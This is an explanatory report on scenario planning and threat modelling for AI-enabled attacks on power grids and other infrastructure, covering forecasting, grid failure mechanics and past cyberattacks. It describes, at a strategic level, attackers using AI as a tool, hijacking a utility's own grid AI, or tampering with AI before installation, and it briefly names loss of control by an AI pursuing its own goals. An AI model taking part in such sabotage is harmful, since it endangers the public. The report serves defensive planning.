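# Scenario planning and theories of victory for preventing AI-enabled attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure

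## What are scenario planning and theories of victory, and why apply them to AI misuse?

A common example in the study of AI risk is an adversary who directs an AI system to shut down a national power grid. Nobody has done this, but Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) included blacked-out cities in its description of a catastrophic AI cyberattack. Researchers, governments and AI companies have begun to plan against such events with two tools borrowed from other fields. Scenario planning, which came out of nuclear strategy and the oil business, tests a plan against several described futures when no one can tell which will occur. A theory of victory describes a lasting safe state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. For a power grid, it would describe the conditions under which nobody could use AI to black out a country, and how utilities, governments and AI companies could create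 those conditions.

### Two readings of the same attack

"An adversary directs AI to shut down the grid" can describe two different events. On the tool reading, the attacker uses an AI model, either their own or one they reach through an account with a company that sells access, to break into a utility's networks and do damage there. On the hijack reading, the attacker takes control of an AI that the utility already runs to help manage the grid, and uses it against the utility.

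The distinction matters because different people have to act in each case. The company that built a general-purpose model can train it to refuse an attacker's requests and can watch for suspicious use. Neither measure helps if the attacker has seized a utility's own software. The danger then depends on how much authority the utility gave that software. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), the most detailed public study of the example, uses the tool reading. The hijack reading becomes more important as utilities install more AI. They have a financial reason to install it, because getting more capacity out of existing infrastructure is cheaper than building new, as the think tank CSIS points out in *AI for the Grid* (2025).

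Under both readings, it matters which computers the attacker reaches. Utilities separate information technology (IT), meaning email, billing and other office systems, from operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. An intruder who gets into the billing system may steal data and cost the company a lot of money without interrupting the power supply. To switch the power off directly, the intruder has to affect the OT. The distinction also applies to the hijack reading, because an AI that only advises the control room can affect the equipment only if a person acts on its advice, while one that issues commands can do so directly.

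Both readings are cases of misuse, in which people intentionally use AI to cause harm. It would be an accident if a software fault made the grid's AI disconnect a region, and loss of control if an AI system worked against its operators to pursue its own goals. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, used much the same division in 2024 and added structural risk, where competition between companies or states pushes everyone towards danger. The categories differ in cause, but the physical damage could be identical. A utility's ability to run its equipment by hand may therefore help against all of them, while a filter that catches malicious requests helps only against misuse.

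A threat model describes who could cause a given harm, by what route and with what means. Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's reach, speed or chance of success compared with what they could do without it. The same model might therefore give a great deal of uplift to an amateur but almost none to a state agency whose staff already know everything in the model's answers.

### Why write scenarios when one could forecast?

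A forecast gives a probability or a number for an outcome that will later be known, such as, say, a 2% chance that a cyberattack cuts power to ten million people before 2030. A scenario describes a possible future or event, not necessarily the most likely one, that planners use to test their plans. For example, they might suppose that a state at war has the best AI model in the world and ask whether the grid operator's emergency plan would still work.

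Convergence Analysis argued for using scenarios in 2024 because the arrival of very powerful AI is hard to forecast. Good forecasters start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, and this event has no similar past cases. Asking experts did not solve the problem. In a large survey that the group cited, by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought experts together with superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and rewarded them for persuading each other. After months of debate, the two groups still gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

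The track record was also poor, though analyses disagreed about how poor. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that its forecasts narrowly beat chance. A more favorable analysis, of a different set of Metaculus questions, found that the yes-or-no forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the forecasters did.

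Convergence was writing about existential risk, meaning extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and explicitly said a massive cyberattack would fall short of that. The argument about base rates still applies to the grid. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reported that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that a senior energy official warned the threat was growing. GovAI estimates that an attack causing $100 billion of damage would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

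Even twenty years without such an attack would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true probability were 14% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no attacks in that time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 5% threshold, the record therefore cannot rule out any annual probability between zero and 14%. For most of those years, attackers also did not have capable AI, so the record is even weaker evidence about the risk now.

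The complaint about forecasting has held up badly since 2024 as a general claim. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest covering a wide variety of events, in September 2026. Good forecasts on ordinary questions are now cheap and quick to produce.

It has held up rather well as a statement about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was, superforecasters and the general public most of all. His own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) calls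 the field a forecasting anomaly because starting from a base rate and adjusting a little, which works best in almost every other field, seems to do worse than other methods here.

The forecasting error that matters most for the grid was underestimating how quickly AI would improve at hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of whom expected AI to advance fast. They did well on several benchmarks but clearly underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. AI systems were solving 35% of the tasks when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. The same people gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that year. OpenAI did raise it, and the forecasters had underestimated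 uplift, the meaningful help that models give non-experts.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a serious counterargument. Drawing on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, it argues that well-known projections overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Both findings can be true, because benchmark tasks are tidy and real work is messy, and an attack on a national grid would be very messy. A planner who moved every date earlier to correct for forecasters' past slowness might predict test scores accurately but still misjudge when an attack becomes possible. It is also unclear whether forecasters will continue to be too slow. Some of the experts behind Astral Codex Ten's account see no special problem with forecasting AI, only one large correlated error that may yet reverse.

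Planners most need conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a blackout would change if a government adopted a particular rule. These forecasts remain unproven. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions around late 2025, the forecasters did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

The case for scenario planning still holds, but it is narrower than the 2024 version. It rests on the particular difficulty of predicting AI and on the lack of any precedent for the attack. Scenario planning doesn't eliminate the need for forecasting, and Convergence Analysis never claimed it would. A plan that works in every scenario needs no probabilities, but most plans work in only some, so someone has to judge which scenarios are likelier. Scenario planning helps by producing a shorter and better list of things to forecast.

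People also confuse scenarios with forecasts. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, looks like a scenario, but its makers meant it as something close to a forecast, the single course of events they thought most probable. They graded it as a forecast in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which found, for instance, that AI company revenue had grown slightly faster than in the story. That would be the wrong test for a blackout scenario, which can be useful without ever coming true. Since events cannot refute such a scenario, the remaining tests are whether it could happen at all and whether taking it seriously would change anyone's plans, and both leave a lot to judgement.

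### Where the two terms come from

Scenario planning began with nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use them, according to the management magazine strategy+business. The method appealed then for much the same reason it does now, which is that there was almost no history to extrapolate from. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) recounts that the oil company Shell set up a long-term planning activity in 1965 that drew on Kahn's work. By 1973 Shell's planners had asked management to imagine an oil crisis. War broke out in the Middle East that October, and an Arab oil embargo followed.

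This is the method's founding success story, and it deserves some caution. Shell (2013), in its own history of the team, wrote that decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst, but a company's account of its managers' state of mind is hard to check. The account does at least show what the planners were trying to do. Their scenarios came with choices Shell could make to limit the damage from a war, so they did not need to predict its date.

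"Theory of victory" also has a history in nuclear strategy. In his 1979 article *Nuclear strategy*, the strategist Colin Gray argued that the United States needed such a theory for nuclear war. He warned that if deterrence failed, a president would have to surrender or go on without a clear strategy. Many people found the idea of winning a nuclear war repugnant, and the phrase still causes some discomfort. Winning is also hard to define. In the US Army journal *Parameters* in 2008, Bartholomees gave the example of Saddam Hussein, who lost the First Gulf War on the battlefield but claimed victory because his regime had survived.

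The term "theory of victory" became more widely used again after 2015, partly through Brad Roberts, an American defence strategist. In *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (Roberts, 2020), he argues that strategies often lack a theory of how to win, in reply to colleagues who thought the term redundant because any strategy already contains one. A strategy can line up goals, methods and resources without stating why the methods should produce the goals, and nobody can test an unstated link. In an article for War on the Rocks, *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, he described the missing piece as a continuous thread of causal links.

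AI governance researchers borrowed the term "theory of victory" from military strategy and use it more loosely. Convergence Analysis, which argued for it at length in 2024, compared the field to a beginner at chess, who does better to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every trap. The comparison suits misuse because an attacker who finds one route closed can look for another, so a list of attacks to prevent has no natural end. The military meaning also fits misuse better than other AI risks in one respect. Roberts, following Clausewitz, places victory at the point where an opponent decides that continuing is not worth it. Unlike a software fault, a person planning to black out a country can make that decision, so a theory of victory for the grid may work partly by changing that person's mind.

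### Who does the work, and what they produce

Convergence Analysis mostly contributes methods. Its research agenda, *AI Clarity* (Bullock, Katzke et al., 2024), divides scenario planning into exploring possible futures and then evaluating strategies across them. The team also planned to withhold sensitive findings because publishing them might speed up reckless AI development. Publishing attack scenarios carries a more direct risk, because attackers could use a detailed enough scenario as instructions.

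The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that writes for policymakers, combined nine uncertain features of the world into a small set of narrative futures, which it says are not predictions. One feature is whether powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and alter) are available. Another is misuse, which the centre counts as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, or shifts election results by more than 3%.

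GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, by contrast studies one threat model at a time. Its *Threat Modeling* series began with bioterrorism in December 2025, then covered the worldwide cost of cybercrime, and reached computer worms and the power grid in July 2026. While the centre's futures describe what kind of world to prepare for, the grid study examines whether one particular attack could happen and what obstacles the attacker would face.

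RAND still writes scenarios that tie new technologies to military contingencies. It has also given the field a scale that ranks cyber attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the leading states) by operational capacity, meaning the people, money, skill and organisation they can bring to an operation. SaferAI, a French non-profit, breaks attacks into steps and estimates a probability for each. The result is a numerical estimate with a range of uncertainty.

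Government planners run exercises and set up the organizations that would manage a real response. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA has run the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which is meant to coordinate government, industry and foreign partners before and during a major incident. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that the collaborative is too small to do this, and cites weak coordination between agencies in lesser incidents. An exercise can expose weak coordination, but a written threat model probably can't, because it usually includes little about who would respond.

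AI companies turn threat models into capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they promise stronger precautions. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded its models from low to critical in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity. One weakness is that the company that sells the models also grades them, and some forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected companies to play down dangerous abilities for that reason. During 2025 OpenAI raised its rating in three of the four areas and removed the fourth, persuasion, from the framework.

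## How does a power grid fail, and what have cyberattacks done so far?

Switching off part of a grid is much easier than keeping it off. Whether a threat model for the grid is realistic depends largely on facts like this, which are about electricity rather than AI.

### Keeping supply and demand equal

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. Engineers track the balance through frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. Most large generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from their rotation, so they slow and the frequency falls.

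Just after a sudden loss of generation, a grid's frequency falls by roughly *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*H*) hertz per second, where *f*₀ is the normal frequency (50 hertz in Europe), Δ*P* is the lost generation as a share of the total, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply their full output. A plausible value of *H* for a grid that runs mostly on conventional power stations is 4 seconds. If a European grid with that value lost 5% of its generation, the frequency would fall by 50 × 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.3 hertz per second. If nothing else changed, it would take a little over three seconds to reach 49 hertz, the point at which European grids start to disconnect customers automatically.

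No operator can react in three seconds, so the first response has to be automatic. Other generators raise their output, using a reserve that operators hold for this purpose. In continental Europe the fastest reserve is 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two very large nuclear reactors. If the reserve runs out, relays cut off blocks of customers so that everyone else keeps their supply. Other relays disconnect a line, transformer or generator within a fraction of a second if its current or voltage goes outside safe limits.

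Operators also try to run the grid so that it can lose any single component without overloading the rest (the N−1 rule). This is the main reason local failures usually don't spread. Storms still cause many local outages. Knake noted in a 2017 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, that 41 weather events cut power to 5.2 million American customers in 2016. Utilities reported three cyber incidents that year, none of which affected customers.

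The mainland United States has three separate grids, called the eastern, western and Texas interconnections. Generators are synchronized only with others in the same interconnection. The links between the three convert the current to direct current and back, which lets power through without letting a collapse in frequency spread. An attacker who wanted to black out the whole country would have to bring down all three.

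### How a failure spreads

When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying moves immediately to other lines. If one of those overloads, its relay disconnects it too, and the remaining lines have to carry even more. This is a cascading blackout, and it can happen even when every relay works as designed.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio. The alarm software in one utility's control room failed, and the operators didn't realise it for more than an hour. Meanwhile, several power lines disconnected after sagging into trees that the utility had failed to trim. After an important high-voltage line overloaded, failures cascaded through the northeastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes and cut power to around 50 million people. Most of the eastern interconnection stayed on because the line disconnections also isolated the failing area. A joint US-Canadian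 task force found no evidence of malicious action.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread through voltage instead. Voltage rose beyond safe limits in parts of Spain, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Mainland Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live, lost power less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation. The lines to France disconnected too, and the rest of Europe kept its supply apart from a brief disturbance near the border. The Spanish government's investigation found no sign of a cyberattack, which many people had suspected that afternoon. The grid operator and the power companies blamed each other for the poor voltage control.

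Both blackouts needed little initial damage, but they also needed a grid that was already weak, which an outsider would find hard to predict. The N−1 rule protects against one failure at a time, on the assumption that unrelated components rarely fail together, but an attacker can deliberately try to cause several failures at once.

### Why the power usually comes back

The relays that spread a blackout also protect equipment from damage. When the Iberian grid collapsed, its power stations were mostly intact and only needed restarting. Restarting is slow because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants, or with power from a neighbouring country. They use these to energise small sections of the grid, add customers in steps so that demand never far exceeds supply, and then join the sections together.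 Portugal's operator restored its transmission network shortly after midnight, about 13 hours after the collapse, and Spain's operator restored its network at about four in the morning.

The 2003 blackout lasted longer, but published accounts tend to exaggerate its length. Knake wrote that it left fifty million people without power for four days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. According to the task force's report, only some parts of the United States were without power for four days. New York City had its power back by the following evening.

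After a grid collapses, the outage will last weeks only if equipment is physically damaged or something blocks the restoration. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a utility can wait more than a year for a replacement. Restoration may be blocked because operators can't see or control their equipment, the backup batteries at substations run down, or an intruder still in the network switches equipment off again.

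A utility that can run its equipment by hand is much harder to block. Knake, citing a report by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, wrote that manual control largely limited the effects of the 2015 attack on Ukraine. He doubted that American utilities could do the same, because their grid is more complex and some newer systems may not allow manual operation. He thought requiring utilities to keep manual controls and practise with them every year might be the most valuable step.

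### What attackers have done

The table lists the main cyberattacks that cut power, reportedly did so, or were meant to. None came close to the scale of the 2003 or 2025 blackouts.

| Attack | Who lost power | For how long | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Up to 225,000 customers | About three hours | Russian military intelligence |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv, about a fifth of the city's demand | About an hour | Russian military intelligence |
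| Ukraine, October 2022 | No public figure | No public figure | Russian military intelligence |
| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | One plant's turbine stopped briefly | Russia, though analysts dispute which agency |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Most of Caracas, reportedly | Minutes for most, three days near a military base | The United States, by unnamed officials' account |
| Britain, July 2026 | Nobody | One small generator stopped for four days | Hackers linked to Iran, by press accounts |

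#### Ukraine

*AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2015 figures and describes the incident as the first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack. A customer here is a metered connection, often a whole household, so the number of people who lost power was higher. In 2017 Knake called the attribution to Russia less than definitive, but the case has become much stronger since. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers, from the unit researchers call Sandworm, over a series of attacks that included the 2015 and 2016 blackouts.

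The 2016 attack was smaller but in one way more worrying. Joe Slowik, an analyst of industrial cyberattacks, argued in 2019 that besides causing the hour-long outage, the attackers tried to disable protective equipment so that the substation would suffer physical damage when engineers restored the power. That attempt failed. If he is right, Sandworm already understood in 2016 that a long blackout requires physical damage, but could not cause it.

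In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempt, which officials said could have cut power to about two million people. The attack that October caused an outage, according to the security company Mandiant, and coincided with a wave of missile strikes on the grid. The missiles did far more harm. In mid-November Ukraine's prime minister said they had disabled almost half of the country's energy system. It's hard to see what the cyberattack added, and a state already willing to fire missiles at a grid may not need cyberattacks to disable it.

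#### Poland

The best-documented recent attack mostly failed. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' program before it could wipe the computers.

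The attackers had enough access to the farms that they might have been able to stop them generating power. CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 at once would still not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The reserve exists to cover such losses. But the conclusion applies only to those 30 sites on that day, and we can infer little from it about an attack on several hundred.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed an attack missing from the first report. The attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. There they did stop a steam turbine, which halted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. The staff responded quickly and residents kept their heating.

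Analysts also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to Berserk Bear, also called Dragonfly, a group the FBI connects to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. According to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*, the Slovak security company ESET instead tied the malware to Sandworm. Dragos' *ELECTRUM*, an intelligence report from an American industrial security company, likewise concludes with moderate confidence that the group behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks was responsible.

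Britain and the EU have since sided with the Polish view. In July 2026, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* and *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), both named Centre 16. Governments may have intelligence that companies lack, but they haven't published it. The attribution matters for threat models because an attack by Sandworm would be a known attacker carrying on as before, while an attack by the FSB group, which had no public record of destructive attacks, would mean that a second Russian agency has begun to sabotage power systems.

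The British announcement also said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. That seems inconsistent with the Polish account, which gives nearly half a million as the number of customers who get heat from the large plant.

#### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 much of Caracas went dark as American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have". Many people took this to mean a cyberattack, although SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* points out that he didn't mention one. Unnamed officials later told the New York Times that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) relays their account that most residents lost power for only a few minutes, while some neighbourhoods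 near the base where Maduro was staying had no power for three days.

Zonouz (2026), in *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights*, attributes the outage entirely to a cyberattack, not to bombed towers or severed lines. But Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, published on the security news site CyberScoop, describes photographs and videos of serious physical damage to at least three substations. Public evidence does not settle the cause, and both may have contributed. A cyberattack could explain the few minutes without power across the city, and the physical damage could explain the three days without power near the base.

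Venezuela also shows why claims of cyberattacks on power grids deserve caution. When most of the country lost power in 2019, President Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that most experts blamed decaying infrastructure, in particular a fire that destroyed transmission lines from the country's main dam.

#### Britain

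Almost everything known about the British case comes from one newspaper. In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power station for four days in July. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) notes that other outlets largely repeated that story and that official sources had confirmed very little. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, acknowledged an incident. In a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, he called the generator tiny and said that nobody had lost power, but he would not say who was responsible. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, thought Iran was probably responsible but warned that another country could have staged the attack to implicate Iran.

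A government source quoted in Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* described the site as "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far too small for its owner to have a legal duty to report the attack. But Phil Tonkin, also of Dragos, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by SecurityWeek that attacks of this kind are often easy to repeat and could work at scale. In 2017 Knake hoped that spreading generation over many small wind and solar sites would limit the damage from an attack. This reduces the harm from losing any one site, but it also leaves a country with thousands of sites whose owners may have little money for security. That weakness matters more if attackers can automate their work. In the same month, US officials warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against industrial devices, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks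 of everyday utilities* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety.

#### What the record leaves out

The public record probably understates what attackers can do. The incident at the second Polish plant did not become public for seven months, and the British one might never have done so without the Telegraph. The record also includes only attacks that someone chose to carry out. In 2023 the United States exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign whose hackers had entered American infrastructure networks and stayed hidden there, apparently to be ready for a future crisis. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the senior energy official whom McDonnell interviewed, thought hackers were probably already waiting inside the IT networks of critical infrastructure. He worried most about small rural utilities that supply military bases and have one IT worker.

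An attacker who gets into an office network is still far from able to cause a blackout, for the reasons given earlier about IT and OT. But the United States may have avoided a large attack partly because of its adversaries' restraint, as well as its good defences. In 2014 the director of the National Security Agency testified that China and a few other countries could probably shut down the American grid. If he was right, those countries have had the ability for over a decade and have chosen not to use it.

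### The Lloyd's scenario

Since no attack has caused a large and lasting blackout, planners have had to imagine one. An influential early attempt was *Business Blackout*, which the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published in 2015. In its scenario, hackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C. Ports close, water pumps stop and death rates rise as health and safety systems fail. According to Insurance Journal, the blackout would cost the American economy $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

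The report was written for insurers, who need to know how much they might have to pay after a rare disaster. It therefore described an improbable but technically possible event, not a forecast. Insurance claims came to $21.4 billion in the main version of the scenario and $71.1 billion in the extreme one, so most of the loss would have been uninsured.

The results depend on a few assumptions. The attackers get into the control rooms of many power stations and remain undetected until they are ready. They target generators, whereas the attackers in Ukraine targeted substations. Knake notes that taking down 10% of the targeted generators is enough to cause the blackout. Most importantly, the attack physically damages about fifty generators. Some areas get their power back within a day, but others wait for weeks.

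The damage accounts for much of the cost. The scenario's main version costs about $2,600 for each person who loses power, while the 2003 blackout cost between $80 and $200 per person on the estimates above. The difference is at least tenfold even after inflation. Part of it comes from the method, since the Cambridge model counted lost economic output over five years, but the length of the outage also matters a great deal. If the same 93 million people lost power for only a day, the cost per person would be much closer to that of 2003, and the total would be well below the $100 billion of the attack that GovAI studied.

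The assumption about damage also has the least support from real attacks. No known cyberattack has destroyed a generator at a working power station, and the scenario requires destroying about fifty at nearly the same time. Such damage is physically possible. In a 2007 test, American government researchers wrecked a large diesel generator through its controls, and the Stuxnet software later destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Knake, who took the scenario seriously, still expected most areas to have power again within days.

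## How do planners list the attacks worth preparing for?

The Lloyd's blackout was one of many scenarios its planners could have written by varying the attacker, target or season. People preparing for AI misuse must also choose, because they can imagine far more attacks than they can study. Most methods of choosing start from strategic parameters, the uncertain features of the world whose values planners combine to make scenarios. The methods differ mainly in how many parameters they can handle.

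### From one parameter to fifteen million combinations

The simplest method varies one parameter and holds everything else fixed. Convergence Analysis gives the example of Korinek, who compared three scenarios: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about five. A grid planner could likewise compare three scenarios that differ only in how long it takes to restore power after an attack, which are few enough to think through one at a time.

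With two parameters, planners usually take two extremes of each and draw a two-by-two grid. Suppose the parameters are whether the most capable AI models are open-weight and whether utilities can run their equipment by hand. Open-weight models give more attackers access to capable AI, which is much more dangerous if utilities can't run their equipment by hand. Planners would miss this interaction if they studied the two parameters separately.

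Hua and Belfield had to accept this kind of loss when they examined whether EU competition law would still work as AI develops. Four of their parameters had three values each and the fifth had six, which gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations. That was too many to reason through, so they mostly assessed each parameter separately. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for direct reasoning at about four to six parameters.

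Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went far past that limit. Working at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, they chose 14 parameters, such as how fast AI improves, who develops it and how well countries cooperate. Four of these had four possible values and ten had three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take nearly 29 years of nonstop work.

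### Cutting the combinations down

General morphological analysis makes such numbers manageable by comparing values two at a time. If two values can't occur together, planners discard every scenario that contains both. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a small example from 2023. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Consistency checks left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

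The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of these, or 128. The centre ruled out, for example, an escalating AI race between the United States and China in a world where AI can't yet automate AI research.

The centre acknowledges that people judge plausibility differently, but much can also depend on how a rule is worded. Another of its rules excludes worlds without an AI treaty in which one developer leads all others by at least a year while the American lead over China is less than a year. This seems sensible if the leading developer is American. But a Chinese developer with a year's lead would also meet both conditions as the centre defined them, so the rule excludes a case that an American grid planner would surely want to keep.

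The centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible, but futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers. The share of its scenarios that contain misuse is therefore not evidence of how likely misuse is.

Kilian and colleagues used surveys to reduce their 15 million combinations to four narratives. They collected 79 responses on how likely each value was and 42 on how much impact it would have. They then averaged the scores for pairs of values instead of assessing each full combination. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the remaining 1,120 pairs into four groups. The narratives range from "Balancing Act", in which AI advances slowly and many groups develop it, to "Emergence", in which one country makes a sudden leap.

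Averaging two likelihood scores is a weak way to judge whether the events go together. Respondents scored an AI arms race at 0.67 and strong international governance at 0.43, which average to 0.55. That is higher than the 0.53 for the team's example pair, human-level AI and a competitive transition to it, even though an arms race and strong governance seem hard to combine. The average is also higher than the lower of the two scores, but two events can never be more likely together than the less likely one is alone. The method therefore relies on someone noticing bad pairs during the consistency check.

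Convergence Analysis points out that the narratives are also only as reliable as the opinions they are based on. In 2022 the respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than in under 20, a forecast that already looks too slow.

### An illustration with 108 cases

A small invented example shows how much each step contributes. Suppose a planner chooses four parameters:

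- **Attacker:** an amateur, a criminal group, a smaller state or a leading state.
- **Target:** a power grid, a water system or a hospital network.
- **Role of AI:** the attacker's tool, an AI that the victim already runs and the attacker hijacks, or an AI that the attacker tampers with before the victim installs it.
- **Defence:** poor security, good security with staff who can't work without their computers, or good security with staff who can.

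The roles follow *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency of how AI changes the risks to infrastructure. It adds a third role, tampering before installation, to the tool and hijack readings. Multiplying the number of options for each parameter gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cases.

The planner then makes three consistency checks. Amateurs probably can't get past good security, which removes 18 cases. They probably can't tamper with an AI supplier's product either, which removes three more. Criminals who want a ransom have little to gain from a victim who can carry on without computers, which removes nine. That leaves 78 cases, and the planner groups them by the measure that would help most.

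| Kind of attack | Cases | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool against a poorly secured site | 12 | Basic security, and AI companies that refuse or detect attackers' requests |
| AI as a tool against a well-secured site that depends on its computers | 9 | Practice in working by hand |
| AI as a tool against a well-secured site that can work by hand | 6 | Spare equipment, and deterring the states that could still succeed |
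| Hijacking the victim's AI | 27 | Limits on what the AI can do without a person's approval |
| Tampering with an AI before installation | 24 | Checks on suppliers, and a way to run the site with the AI off |

Grouping the cases affects the list of measures more than the checks do. The checks removed 30 cases, but those cases would have fitted into the same five groups. If the planner later decided that AI had made amateurs much more capable, the counts would change but the list of measures would stay the same.

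The grouping still depends on who will use it. The table no longer separates targets by type because the same general measures help all three types. But a planner responsible for emergency medical care would keep hospitals separate, since some patients can't wait for the power to return.

### Causal maps and threat models

A causal map tries to explain how an attack would unfold, which checks and groups do not. It has arrows from each parameter to the ones it influences. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, maps 26 parameters that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, each with its own set of smaller ones. A planner can represent a new policy as a change to one parameter and follow the arrows to its effect on the risk.

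Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile because planners have to get so much right before the map is useful. A simple map may not describe complex, unprecedented events. The 2003 blackout, for instance, involved both failed alarm software and untrimmed trees, which a map could easily have put on separate branches.

Threat modelling covers fewer kinds of attack but follows one in more detail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts two classic tools from safety engineering. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to everything that could cause it, while an event tree starts with a first event, such as an intrusion, and follows its possible consequences.

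A planner who works backwards from a blackout that lasts for weeks would soon arrive at damaged equipment or a blocked restoration. Working backwards helps planners find what every successful attack has in common, and so where one defence might stop many attacks. Working forwards from an attack is better for finding consequences the attacker didn't intend.

### How SaferAI chose nine scenarios

SaferAI combined the two approaches, using parameters to choose its scenarios and then building a threat model for each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). It counts 560 possible combinations, the number you would get by multiplying RAND's five grades of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack.

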